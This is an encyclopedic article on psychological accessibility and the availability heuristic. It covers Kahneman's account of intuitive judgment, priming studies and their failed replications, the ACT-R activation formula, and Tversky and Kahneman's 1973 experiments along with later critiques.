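# Accessibility and intuitive judgment: how ease of recall and salience shape estimates of probability and value

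## Accessibility and the claim about intuitive judgment

In psychology, accessibility is the ease with which a particular mental content comes to mind for a given person in a given situation. People tend to judge how common, likely or valuable something is by the contents that come to mind easily. For example, a resident who doesn't know their town's divorce rate can still think of couples they know, and if several divorces come to mind quickly, the rate will seem high. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) used a version of this example in *Availability* to introduce the availability heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people judge frequency or probability by how easily instances or associations come to mind.

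Accessibility is a broader concept than the heuristic, and its meaning has changed. Eitam and Higgins, in *Motivation in Mental Accessibility*, recall that the word first referred to how much outside stimulation a stored idea needs before it becomes active in thought. In that sense, someone who read about a divorce at breakfast has a more accessible idea of divorce for a while afterwards, even if they do not think of it again, because a weaker prompt would now bring it to mind. Kahneman (2002), in his economics Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, took his definition from a 1996 chapter by the same E. Tory Higgins and acknowledged broadening it. He called an idea accessible if it comes to mind easily for any reason, whether because of a recent reminder, because the thing stands out, or because the person is looking for it.

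He also applied the term to every kind of mental content. For the resident, the accessible thing may be a single example (a neighbour's divorce), a category (unhappy marriages), an attribute (how well a couple gets on, which is easier to sense than their odds of separating) or a particular value ("one in two"). Kahneman's lecture is mostly about attributes. He adds that people usually give too much weight to values that come to mind easily, and that considering such a value as a possible answer tends to pull the final estimate towards it.

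### Neighbouring terms

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information *available* if it is in memory and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the present conditions. To show that information can be available without being accessible, they played recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school pupils in Toronto and analysed the answers of 929 of them. The name of a category came before each word or small group of words, so that "four-footed animals" preceded "cow" and "rat". Half of the pupils then wrote the words they remembered on numbered blank lines, while the other half wrote them on sheets that listed the category names.

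The category names helped most with the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, raising average recall by 19.8 words, or 126 percent. Since all the pupils had heard that list under the same conditions, the pupils given blank lines must also have had the extra words in memory. Guessing from the category names does not explain the gap. For the list with the smallest statistically reliable gap, Tulving and Pearlstone calculated that lucky guesses would add about 0.16 words per pupil, less than a tenth of the actual difference.

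Koriat (2000) gives the everyday example of an acquaintance's name that one cannot recall now but later recalls or recognises in a list. Similarly, the resident bases their estimate on only some of the divorces they know about, and other cues would have brought a different set to mind.

Tversky and Kahneman muddled this vocabulary in their 1973 paper by using "availability" for the ease with which things come to mind, which is much closer to what Tulving and Pearlstone had called accessibility. They warned in a footnote that their usage differed from that of some memory researchers, but the warning did little good, and Kahneman later accepted the blame on behalf of them both for what he called a "terminological confusion". He explained that the availability heuristic, which has kept its name, rests on an assessment of accessibility.

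Felt ease, the experience of recall as easy or difficult, is harder to separate from accessibility. A thought can come to mind easily without the person noticing the ease or concluding anything from it. The terminology adds to the confusion, because researchers also call the hypothesis about experienced ease "accessibility-as-information", as Menon and Raghubir (2003) note in their work on consumer behaviour. In *Accessibility Revisited*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (2002) argue that any recall task gives a person two kinds of information: the content they recall and the experience of how hard it was to recall. A reminder changes both, because it brings a thought to mind and makes it come easily, so an experimenter who only reminds people of something cannot tell whether the content or the ease changed their judgment. Tversky and Kahneman held that people can sense how easily they could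 recall instances without actually searching for them, much as one can see that a puzzle is difficult before trying to solve it.

Salience is the degree to which something stands out from its surroundings and draws attention. *Salience and Cognitive Accessibility* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2015) lists unique, colourful, bright, moving and unexpected things as typical cases. Salience is only one of several causes of accessibility. In an example of Kahneman's, a large green letter appears with a small blue one, and "green" comes to mind first. If viewers are told to look for the smaller letter, its features become accessible too, although the green letter stands out just as much as before.

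### Kahneman's general proposition

Kahneman's main illustration of accessibility is a pair of pictures of the same blocks, stacked in a tower in one and laid out flat in the other. Viewers of the tower have an immediate impression of its height and of the area of the top block, but they have to work out the total area the blocks would cover if laid flat, for instance by multiplying the area of one block by the number of blocks. In the flat display, they see the total area at a glance and have to compute the height of the tower that could be built. Both pictures contain the same information and differ only in which property the viewer gets without effort. That also depends on the viewer, since Kahneman expects that long practice would make the imaginary tower almost as easy to see as the real one.

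This is a demonstration, not an experiment, and it relies on readers agreeing about what they see. Kahneman does say how to test such claims. People should be slower to judge a less accessible property, and their judgments of it should suffer more while they hold several digits in memory. Such tests are important for a concept as broad as his, because without them "the height came to mind because it was accessible" would be circular.

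Kahneman turns the observation into a claim about judgment using two labels that the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed. System 1 covers mental processes that are fast, automatic, effortless and associative. System 2 covers processes that are slow, effortful, deliberately controlled and able to follow rules. Impressions, such as an impression of the tower's height, belong to System 1 and are involuntary. Judgments are always intentional and so involve System 2, but Kahneman calls a judgment intuitive when it directly reflects an impression.

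He also writes that System 2 "monitors" System 1, which makes the systems sound like two people inside the head. Kahneman (2003), in a journal version of *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, explains the phrase as shorthand for a prediction about what happens when something disrupts effortful thinking. People busy with a demanding task are much more likely to blurt out the first thing that comes to mind.

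People often check their intuitive answers only lightly, even when nothing distracts them. Shane Frederick, who worked with Kahneman on this theory, gave students a puzzle. Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball, so what is the price of the ball? Nearly everybody says that 10 cents came to mind first, but the right answer is 5 cents. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students gave a wrong answer, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan. The arithmetic is trivial, so Kahneman infers that these students had not checked their answers.

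Kahneman's general proposition is that highly accessible impressions control judgments and preferences unless deliberate thought modifies or overrides them. He ranks four outcomes by how common he thinks they are. Most often, an intuitive answer comes to mind and the person accepts it. Less often, the person uses it as a starting point and adjusts it, usually by too little. Sometimes no intuitive answer comes to mind and the person has to reason from scratch. Most rarely, the person sees that the intuitive answer breaks a rule they accept, and rejects it. Kahneman based this ranking on casual observation, so it carries much less weight than the general proposition.

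In a third version of the essay, *A perspective on judgment and choice* (2003), Kahneman nonetheless describes intuitive thinking as generally skilled and successful. One of his standard examples is the chess master who walks past a board and sees mate in three moves, because years of practice have made the right move accessible. The proposition is awkward for economics because people will be swayed by the features of a decision that come to mind easily and will largely ignore the others, even though the accessible features may not be the relevant ones. The rational agent of economic theory would treat the two pictures of blocks as equivalent and give each feature of a decision the weight it deserves.

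Schwarz and colleagues agree that accessible information shapes judgments, but they argue that knowing what came to mind isn't enough to predict a judgment, because it also depends on how the person uses the thought. Suppose the resident remembers a friend's bitter divorce. If they treat it as typical of marriages in the town, marriages there will look fragile. If they compare the couple next door with it, that couple may look unusually happy. Because the same memory can shift judgments in opposite directions, Kahneman's proposition is better read as a claim about where judgments start than as a way to predict them.

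### From ease back to frequency

Ease of recall is a useful clue to frequency because the two are related. Tversky and Kahneman list three regularities that people learn over a lifetime: instances of large classes are easier to recall than instances of small ones, likely events are easier to imagine than unlikely ones, and two things that often occur together become strongly associated. They call the last of these, that repetition strengthens an association, "perhaps the oldest law of memory known to man". Someone who relies on the availability heuristic reasons in the other direction, inferring that something is probably frequent because it came to mind easily.

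Frequency is only one cause of ease of recall. In a hypothetical set of 100 kinds of event, 10 are common and 90 are rare. Nine of the common kinds are easy to recall, but so are 18 of the rare kinds, because they are dramatic or recent. Although frequent things are usually easy to recall in this example, two thirds of the 27 easily recalled kinds are rare. How accurately people can judge frequency by ease of recall depends on how many rare things are easy to recall for other reasons, which the person making the judgment seldom knows.

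The resident's estimate can go wrong in two ways, and perfect memory would prevent only the second. First, the couples they know may differ from the couples in the town, for instance because most of their friends are young. Second, the couples who come to mind may differ from all those they know, since a noisy divorce is easier to remember than twenty quiet years of marriage.

Difficulty of recall can mislead in the same way. Schwarz and colleagues point out that someone who fails to name any famous Spanish matadors should conclude only that they know little about bullfighting, not that there are none. People who go from "I can hardly think of any" to "there are hardly any" are assuming that they know the field.

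A person can remember many cases accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion because they searched for the wrong cases. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient might attempt suicide. Patients who made an attempt are easier to remember than depressed patients who did not, so the clinician thinks of them, notices that nearly all were severely depressed, and concludes that this patient is in great danger. But the relevant figure is the share of depressed patients who attempt suicide, and only a minority do. Tversky and Kahneman offered the case as an illustration and presented no data of their own on clinicians.

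The resident's judgment can depend on accessibility by at least five routes:

- They may take the felt ease of recall as a sign in itself that divorce is common.
- They may go by the retrieved content, such as the share of divorced couples among those they thought of.
- If the question is whether one particular couple will divorce, they may try to imagine how it could come about, and judge by how readily a plausible story occurs to them.
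- A divorce with high salience, say one that the whole street could hear, may draw their attention and count for more than the uneventful marriages around it.
- They may answer an easier question, such as how unhappy the couple looks, and give the result as their estimate of the chance of divorce, which psychologists call attribute substitution.

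## What makes a thought come to mind

All five routes start with something coming to mind. *A perspective on judgment and choice* traces the question of why one idea comes to mind rather than another to the British empiricist philosophers, who answered it with laws of association. The behaviourists later hoped to find a single formula that would predict a response from an organism's history and present circumstances. Psychologists still have only an incomplete list of causes, some in the situation and some in the person's past.

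### Causes in the situation

The most obvious cause is the object itself. Kahneman shows a display of lines of different lengths. Viewers immediately sense the average length, because people automatically form a fairly accurate impression of the typical member of a set of similar things. They have no such impression of the total length and must work it out.

Physical salience, like that of the large green letter, depends on contrast with the surroundings. Economists have since turned this idea into a mathematical "salience function".

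People can also choose what to pay attention to, and a speaker's wording can influence what they notice. "Team A beat team B" and "Team B lost to team A" report the same result, but each sentence draws attention to its grammatical subject and so brings different thoughts to mind. Someone who hears that Anna divorced Tom will probably think first about Anna's reasons.

Things that arouse emotion or meet a need attract attention on their own. All their features then become accessible, including irrelevant ones, which is why a billboard with an attractive face can sell tyres. A person's strong emotions or needs also make related thoughts more accessible and other thoughts less so. Kahneman cites a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to value chances of receiving kisses, electric shocks or money. People paid less attention to the exact probability when the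 outcome was a kiss or a shock than when it was money. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured people's valuations rather than their thoughts.

A cue brings to mind what a person associates with it. People recognise "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading "cat". Context can also determine what someone sees. Kahneman reproduces a figure in which the same shape looks like a letter among letters and like a number among numbers. People who see only one version don't notice that the shape is ambiguous.

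A cue can also bring up several memories that compete with each other. Someone with a new telephone number may keep recalling the old one. Similarly, the resident may keep recalling two noisy divorces and so fail to think of quieter couples. Psychologists call this interference, and some models of probability judgment build on it.

### How past use adds up

A memory becomes easier to retrieve each time a person uses it, and the benefit of each use fades. A standard formula for this comes from ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that the psychologist John Anderson developed with colleagues:

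B = ln(Σ t^−d)

Here B is the activation of a memory before any cue affects it, t is the time since one past use, and d is the rate of fading, which modellers usually set at 0.5. The sum runs over all past uses. With d = 0.5, each use contributes 1/√t to the sum, so its contribution halves whenever its age quadruples.

Suppose the resident heard about a neighbour's divorce 20 times, all about 400 days ago, and about a colleague's divorce once, yesterday. With time measured in days, each old mention contributes 1/√400 = 0.05, so the 20 together contribute 1, and B = ln 1 = 0. Yesterday's mention contributes 1/√1 = 1, so B is again 0 and the two memories are equally active.

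The tie doesn't last. Three days later the single mention contributes only 1/√4 = 0.5, which gives B = −0.69, while the 20 old ones still add up to 0.996 and B has barely moved. An hour after the resident heard the colleague's news, on the other hand, that one mention was worth about 98 of the old ones. So a recent reminder has a large effect that fades quickly, and frequent use has one that lasts. (The negative values mean nothing special. Counting in hours would shift every B by the same amount.)

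ACT-R then adds a boost from the present cue. To represent interference, the model makes the boost to each memory smaller when many memories share that cue. The formula for B has no term for emotion or for how striking an event was.

Very frequent use produces long-standing habits of thought. Markus (1977), in *Self-Schemata and Processing Information About the Self*, describes one kind, the generalisations people form about themselves from experience and use to organise new information. Such habits also affect how people see others. Higgins, King and Mavin (1982), in *Individual construct accessibility and subjective impressions and recall*, ran two studies in which 48 undergraduates listed the characteristics of people they knew. The researchers counted a trait as accessible for a student who mentioned it often (in the first study) or early (in the second). A week or two later, the students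 read about a stranger whose behaviour showed some of their accessible traits and some inaccessible ones. They left out more of the behaviour related to inaccessible traits, both in their impressions of the stranger and in their recall of the text.

Skill is a habit that long practice has made useful. An experienced nurse notices signs of heart failure that a beginner would miss. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire captains under pressure rarely choose between options, because usually only one comes to mind. This saves time, but the captain doesn't sense that he or she has passed over an alternative. Kahneman attributes doubt to deliberate thought, because to doubt, a person must notice that they could think something incompatible about the same situation.

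### Natural assessments

People register some attributes of nearly everything they meet, without intention or effort. Tversky and Kahneman called these natural assessments. Size, distance and loudness are simple examples. Kahneman also lists similarity, how readily one thing seems to cause another, surprise, good or bad feeling, mood, and fluency, which is how smoothly a person perceives or remembers something. Felt ease is therefore itself a natural assessment. The resident notices without deciding to that a couple resembles another couple who divorced, or that a name was slow to come back.

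Good and bad feelings seem to arise especially fast. Kahneman describes an experiment that John Bargh reported in 1997, in which people moved a lever as soon as a word appeared on a screen. Half of them always pulled it towards themselves and half always pushed it away. The meaning of the words was irrelevant to the task, yet people were relatively faster to pull for pleasant words such as "love" and to push for unpleasant ones such as "vomit". Kahneman concludes that they evaluated each word before they were aware of its meaning. One experiment is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, and a more famous experiment of Bargh's has since failed to replicate.

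People register some things that might have happened. For example, they see a horse that was catching up at the finish as having almost won. But they have no similar impression of how uncertain their own knowledge is. Kahneman argues that intuitive judgments of probability therefore have to draw on attributes such as similarity and fluency, which have no built-in connection with uncertainty.

### Priming a trait

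In priming, recent exposure to something makes a related thought temporarily more accessible. If priming affects judgment, seeing an irrelevant word should be able to change what people think of a stranger a few minutes later. Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977) tested this in *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation* with 60 Princeton undergraduates in six groups of ten.

The students first took part in what they believed was a study of perception. They named the background colours of ten slides while remembering a different word for each. Four of the ten words were personality traits. In a supposedly separate study of reading, they then read about Donald, who had climbed Mount McKinley, driven in a demolition derby and piloted a jet-powered boat without knowing much about boats. Pilot readers had been equally likely to call this behaviour adventurous or reckless. The rest of the text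 was just as ambiguous. For example, Donald could seem independent or aloof.

Among students who had remembered words like "adventurous", seven out of ten described Donald mostly in positive terms and one mostly in negative terms. Among those who had remembered words like "reckless", the numbers were reversed. More than half of the trait words students chose were synonyms of the ones they had remembered, such as "loner" for "aloof", so the students weren't simply repeating words. Pleasant or unpleasant words that didn't fit Donald, such as "neat" or "clumsy", had no such effect, so a good or bad mood can't easily explain the result.

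The students also rated how desirable Donald was, on a scale from −5 to +5, but the evidence from these ratings is weaker. Right after the reading, the average rating was 0.8 among students given fitting positive words and 0.3 among those given fitting negative words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten to fourteen days later, the averages were 1.0 and −0.8. Higgins and colleagues suggest that students at first discounted descriptions they knew to be biased, and later forgot to. This explanation may be right, but they offered it after seeing the results, and the later difference only just reached statistical significance.

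Srull and Wyer (1979) tested whether more priming has a larger effect and whether the effect fades, much as the activation formula suggests. Participants made three-word sentences from sets of four words. In one condition, 80 percent of the sentences described hostile acts, such as "break his nose", and in another, 20 percent did. Participants then read about a different Donald, who among other things insisted that a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty. Those who had made more hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a 0-to-10 scale.

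This enormous effect came from a small experiment, with 96 participants divided among 24 conditions, four in each. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, note that the original statistics may also contain an error, a possibility Wyer himself raised. They repeated the main comparison at 26 sites, using a preregistered plan that Wyer had checked. They also changed Donald's name to "Ronald" to avoid reminding participants of Donald Trump.

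The 22 laboratories that recruited enough people had 5,610 participants in total. The mostly hostile sentences raised ratings of Ronald's hostility by 0.08 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.16). Participants also rated a list of ambiguous acts, and those ratings differed by 0.08 points in the opposite direction to the one predicted. McCarthy and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't produce an effect that researchers could routinely detect.

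Srull and Wyer had tested people in a laboratory in groups of four to eight, while the replication used lecture halls with at least 50 people, a change that Wyer had warned might matter. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, therefore moved the experiment back into the laboratory. Each of 29 teams ran it once with the 2018 materials and once with materials it had developed for its own participants. The effects were 0.09 and 0.05 standard deviations, and neither differed reliably from zero, so the lecture halls no longer convincingly explain the first failure. Neither project repeated the 1977 procedure, but that experiment had only ten people per group and can't carry much weight alone.

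### Which kinds of priming survive

Semantic priming, in which a word speeds up the recognition of a related word, is well established. An earlier English-language project found that people responded 23 to 25 milliseconds faster after a related word. Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, found the effect again with 25,163 participants and 19 languages. The effect is clear on average but hard to measure reliably for any particular pair of words.

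Some psychologists make the stronger claim that a subtle reminder changes attitudes, judgments of people or behaviour, an effect they call social priming. In the best-known example, Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that people walked more slowly after seeing words about old age. Each of the two original experiments had 30 participants. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a catalogue of replication attempts, now lists that finding as reversed.

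In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 social priming findings. Twelve of the 18 replications that involved an original author found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations. Some defenders argue that original authors know how to create the right conditions. That may be true, but if they can't explain those conditions to anyone else, the effect is of little use for explaining everyday judgment.

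Not everyone accepts this verdict. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Dai and colleagues combined the published studies, corrected for bias and found a real effect. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that such corrections are imperfect when journals have mostly published successes. The problem may be serious. Weingarten and colleagues (2016) had found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation in an earlier meta-analysis, but Sotola (2022) reanalysed the same literature and estimated that only about 12 percent of its significant results would replicate, according to the blog Replication Index.

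Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, object that critics have defined the category of social priming badly and that other priming effects are robust. In a reply to commentators, *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, they admit that the research had problems but argue that replicating hand-picked studies is not a systematic test. They have a point about coverage, since Mac Giolla and colleagues left out experiments that expose the same person to several primes and compare the responses, a design that usually detects small effects better. Even so, the independent replications are the best evidence available on the studies they cover, and they do not support the idea that a stray word changes how people judge a stranger minutes later. There is no doubt that a word briefly makes related words easier to recognise.

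### Is "accessible" just a name for what drove the judgment?

A sceptic may suspect that accessibility explains nothing, because a psychologist can use it to explain opposite judgments. If the resident says that divorce is common, the psychologist can say that divorces were accessible, and if the resident says that it is rare, that happy marriages were.

Kahneman argues in *A perspective on judgment and choice* that "it came to mind because it was accessible" sounds circular but isn't, because researchers can test accessibility in other ways. He mentions reaction time, interference from a second task (such as holding digits in memory), and asymmetric priming, which he doesn't explain. Presumably he means that if similarity is more accessible than probability, a question about probability should bring similarity to mind more than the reverse.

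An experiment by Warren (1972), which Higgins and colleagues describe, measured accessibility without relying on a judgment. People had to name the colour of the ink in which a word was printed and ignore the word. They were slower to do this for "tree" if they had just met "elm", "oak" and "maple", because the word had become harder to ignore. The 1982 study of habitual traits also avoids circular reasoning, because the students listed their traits at least a week before they read about the stranger. The activation formula avoids it too, because it needs only a record of past uses.

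Other measures of accessibility are harder to separate from the judgments that accessibility is meant to explain. Kahneman writes, for example, that mentioning a social group makes its stereotypical traits more accessible, and his evidence is that people then recognise those traits in behaviour more readily. But recognising a trait in someone's behaviour is already a judgment, so a psychologist who measures accessibility this way can't also use accessibility to explain that judgment.

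Kahneman concedes there is "no general theoretical account of accessibility" and no prospect of one soon. He thinks this matters little, and compares the known causes of accessibility to the Gestalt principles of perception, rules about which shapes people see as belonging together. Researchers use those rules successfully without a general theory. The comparison works when an experimenter changes one cause and holds the others constant, because researchers can then predict the direction of the effect from the known causes.

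The list of causes works less well when the causes conflict, as they usually do outside the laboratory. The activation formula weighs recency against repetition, so one mention yesterday counts as much as 20 mentions 400 days ago. There is no comparable rule for how many mentions a frightening picture is worth, or for whether a lifelong habit of noticing honesty outweighs a loud voice. If the resident has heard often about quiet, happy marriages and once about a violent divorce, the list doesn't predict which will come to mind first. A researcher would have to measure that separately, for instance by timing the resident's recall, before using it to explain the estimate.

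## Judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind

If people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, they must be able to tell how easily they could recall examples, and they should misjudge frequency when rarer things are easier to recall. Tversky and Kahneman tested both predictions in the ten studies of their 1973 paper. About 1,500 people took part, mostly students in Oregon, at Stanford and in Israeli high schools.

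### Forecasting one's own recall

In the first study, 42 people saw grids of nine letters. For each grid, half of them had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from the letters in two minutes, and the other half spent two minutes writing words. Each person did both tasks, on different grids. For XUZONLCJM, the average estimate was 4.9 words and the average output was 1.3. For TAPCERHOB, the averages were 16.0 and 22.4. Across all 16 grids, average estimates and average output correlated at 0.96. In the second study, 28 people did the same two tasks with members of categories such as flowers and Russian novelists, and the correlation was 0.93.

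Nobody can write 20 words in seven seconds, so people must have used a quicker method to make their estimates. Tversky and Kahneman suggest two possibilities. People may find the first few words and extrapolate, which works because recall slows in a regular way as examples run out. Or they may sense how much they know without recalling any of it, just as people can often tell that they would recognise a word they can't recall.

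The correlations are a little less impressive than they look. They compare averages from different people, so they show that the group as a whole knew which grids were hard, but not how well each person could forecast their own output. Everyone had also practised on six problems, each time making an estimate and then writing words. The estimates were too high for the hardest grid and too low for the easiest, a bias towards the middle that also appears in people's estimates of letter frequency.

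### Paths, committees and cards

Tversky and Kahneman then gave people problems with far too many examples to list. In one, 54 people judged which of two figures made of x's had more paths. A path runs from the top row to the bottom row and passes through exactly one x in each row. Figure A had three rows of eight x's, and Figure B had nine rows of two.

A path through A takes one of eight x's in each of three rows, so there are 8³ = 512 paths. A path through B takes one of two x's in each of nine rows, so there are also 2⁹ = 512. But 46 of the 54 people thought A had more paths. The median estimates were 40 for A and 18 for B.

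Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that paths in A are easier to see. Straight columns come to mind first, and A has eight of them while B has two. Paths in A are also shorter, and they are easier to tell apart because two of them share an eighth of their x's on average, compared with half in B.

In another problem, 118 students estimated how many different committees of a given size ten people could form. For committees of two, the answer is (10 × 9)/2 = 45. There are also 45 possible committees of eight, because every choice of eight members leaves out a different pair. The true number peaks at 252 for committees of five, but the median estimates fell as the committees got larger. It is easy to picture ten people splitting into five separate pairs, but any two committees of eight share at least six members, which makes them hard to tell apart. Another 178 students gave very similar answers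 to a mathematically identical problem, which asked how many ways a bus could make a given number of stops at ten stations.

Nearly all these estimates were too low. Tversky and Kahneman think that people extrapolate from what they see at first glance and don't allow for how fast combinations multiply. To test this, they gave students five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and only 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Multiplying the first three numbers gives 336 in the descending version but only 6 in the ascending one.

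In the path and committee studies, nobody measured how easily people could think of paths or committees, so the explanation depends on readers agreeing that columns and pairs are easy to picture. Tversky and Kahneman ran a better test in their seventh study, where they kept the mathematics the same and changed how people thought about the problem.

Tversky and Kahneman showed 73 students a figure with six rows, each containing five X's and one O. A path through the figure passes through one symbol in each row, and the students estimated what percentage of paths would contain six X's and no O's, five X's and one O, and so on. Of the 6⁶ = 46,656 possible paths, 5⁶ = 15,625 (33.5 percent) contain only X's, while 6 × 5⁵ = 18,750 (40.2 percent) contain exactly one O, because the O can be in any of the six rows. Yet 54 of the 73 students thought all-X paths were more common, and only 13 thought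 the opposite. At Stanford, 38 of 50 undergraduates made the same mistake even though they were offered a dollar for the right answer. X's outnumber O's in every row, so an all-X path is the easiest to trace.

Another 82 people got the same problem as a card game. Six players each receive one card from a shuffled deck in which five sixths of the cards carry an X and the rest an O. People were asked how often all six players get an X, and how often five get an X and one gets an O. If the deck is large, the answers are again 33.5 and 40.2 percent. Of the 82 people, 71 (87 percent) correctly thought that five X's and one O would be more common, compared with 18 percent of those given the figure.

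Tversky and Kahneman attribute the change to a second heuristic, representativeness, in which people judge an outcome likely if it resembles the population or process it comes from. Five X's and one O match the proportions in the deck exactly, and the card players reached the right answer mainly because of this match, not by counting the possibilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's view, people tend to use availability when a problem draws attention to individual examples, and representativeness when it draws attention to general features such as the proportions in a deck.

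Because the true percentages are the same in both versions, the difference must come from how people thought about the problem. But a theory with two heuristics is harder to refute, since a researcher who picks the heuristic after seeing the answers can explain almost any result. In this study, however, Tversky and Kahneman had a reason to expect each result before they collected the answers.

### Famous names and familiar pairs

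In the last three studies, people listened to recorded lists, which let Tversky and Kahneman set the true frequencies and measure recall in separate groups.

The study of famous names used four lists of 39 names, read aloud at one name every two seconds. Two lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and the other two reversed the sexes. The famous names included Richard Nixon and Elizabeth Taylor, and the less famous ones included William Fulbright and Lana Turner. Of the 99 people who judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

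Another 86 people wrote down all the names they could remember. On average, they remembered 12.3 famous names out of 19, but only 8.4 of the 20 others. Famous names therefore made up about 59 percent of the names they recalled, but only 49 percent of the list. A listener who treated the names they remembered as a fair sample would have concluded that the sex with the famous names was in the majority.

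The other two studies were about illusory correlation, the mistaken belief that two things often occur together. The psychologist Loren Chapman had shown people word pairs in 1967 and found that they overestimated how often they had seen related pairs such as "bacon–eggs". Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people take a strong association between two words as a sign that they have seen the pair often. But bacon and eggs were already strongly associated before the experiment, so the strength of the association did not show how often the pair had appeared in it.

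To test whether people judge word pairs as more frequent when they are easier to recall, researchers played 20 pairs to 98 people. Each second word was paired with both a related first word and an unrelated one, as in "knife–fork" and "head–fork". Some related pairs, such as "gown–clown", were related only by sound. Listeners heard half of the pairs twice and half three times. Thirty listeners then saw the first words and tried to recall the second. Of the pairs they had heard three times, they recalled 85 percent of the related ones and 41 percent of the unrelated ones. The other 68 listeners judged whether each pair had come up two or three times. They gave higher frequencies to related pairs, although both kinds had been equally frequent.

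The final study used pairs of personality traits and put each trait in only one pair. Listeners recalled 41 percent of the second words in related pairs, such as "alert–witty", and 19 percent of those in unrelated pairs, such as "clumsy–mature". Again, a separate group judged the related pairs to be more frequent. A third group rated how likely they would have been to recall each second word, and their average ratings correlated with actual recall at 0.84.

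These biases were small compared with how much people got right. In both studies, people gave higher estimates to pairs they had heard more often, and Tversky and Kahneman describe the judgments of trait pairs as generally accurate, with a "slight but highly systematic" bias.

Illusory correlation can matter in practice. Loren and Jean Chapman gave untrained people drawings by hypothetical patients, together with diagnoses. The participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. A separate group had said that suspiciousness made them think of eyes more than of any other part of the body. The illusion persisted even when the true correlation was negative, and it kept people from noticing real correlations. Without training, the participants arrived at much of the same unproven folklore that clinicians used to interpret such drawings.

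### The letter study and its critics

The third study became the standard textbook example of the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) is more common as the first or the third letter in English words of three or more letters. All five are more common as the third letter, but it's easier to think of words that begin with K, such as "kitchen", than words with K in third place, such as "ask".

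Of the 152 people, 105 judged that most of the five letters appear more often first in a word than third, and 47 judged that most appear more often third. The median estimate for every letter was that it comes first twice as often as third. In other versions of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the study with students from 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. On the original measure, the effect almost disappeared. Of 3,088 people, 1,612 (52 percent) chose first place for most of the letters, compared with 69 percent in 1973. The effect fell from 0.82 to 0.09 standard deviations. Ebersole and colleagues found no sign that the effect weakened as the semester went on, as it should have if students were learning about the heuristic in class.

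They also asked how many times each letter comes first for every ten times it comes third, and converted the answers into a score on which zero means that both positions are equally common. The average was −0.79, which differs clearly from zero (t(2901) = −26.77, d = −0.50). Ebersole and colleagues interpret the negative score as a strong bias towards first place, and FORRT's replication atlas lists the replication as successful on this basis. However, their printed formula gives negative scores to answers below ten, which mean that the letter is more common in third place. Either the published description contains a mistake or participants on average judged the letters to be more common in third place. The choices between first and third place are therefore safer evidence, and they show a tiny effect.

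Critics also object to the choice of letters. Eight consonants are more common in third place than in first. Tversky and Kahneman used five of them, leaving out X and Z because they are rare, and D because it is more common in third place only in three-letter words. Their choice makes sense if the aim is to show that availability can mislead people, because first place is the right answer for the other 12 consonants. But as Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden pointed out in 1991, someone who knows only that most consonants are more common in first place would get all five letters wrong without trying to recall any words.

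In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*, Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested this idea and three others. They asked German speakers to compare how often each of 13 letters, including vowels, appears in first and second place in words. For each letter, they calculated the share of first-place words that each account predicted people would estimate. Two of the accounts are versions of the availability heuristic, so they had other students produce words with each letter in each position.

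Under the account that Sedlmeier and colleagues favour, people keep rough track of how often each letter occurs in each position, but their estimates regress, meaning that they move towards the middle:

estimate = actual share − 0.7 × (actual share − 50%)

The figure of 0.7 comes from a 1953 study in which people estimated how common each letter of the alphabet is. In German, the actual share is about 20 percent for R and 99 percent for G, so people should estimate about 41 and 65 percent. The table shows how closely people's estimates rose and fell with each prediction, where 1 is a perfect match.

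| Account | Predicted estimate of the first-place share | Study 1, vowels and consonants | Study 2 | Study 3, vowels and consonants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability by number | First-place words as a share of all words that people list in 10 seconds per position | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Availability by speed | Time to find a second-place word, as a share of the time to find one for each position | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
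| Letter class | 56.5% for any consonant, 43.1% for any vowel | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Regressed frequencies | The formula above | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The regressed-frequency account did best in all three studies. In the third, the 77 participants first spent 90 seconds on each of four of the letters, listing words with that letter in first and second place. This should have strongly encouraged them to rely on the words they could think of, but their estimates still followed the actual frequencies more closely.

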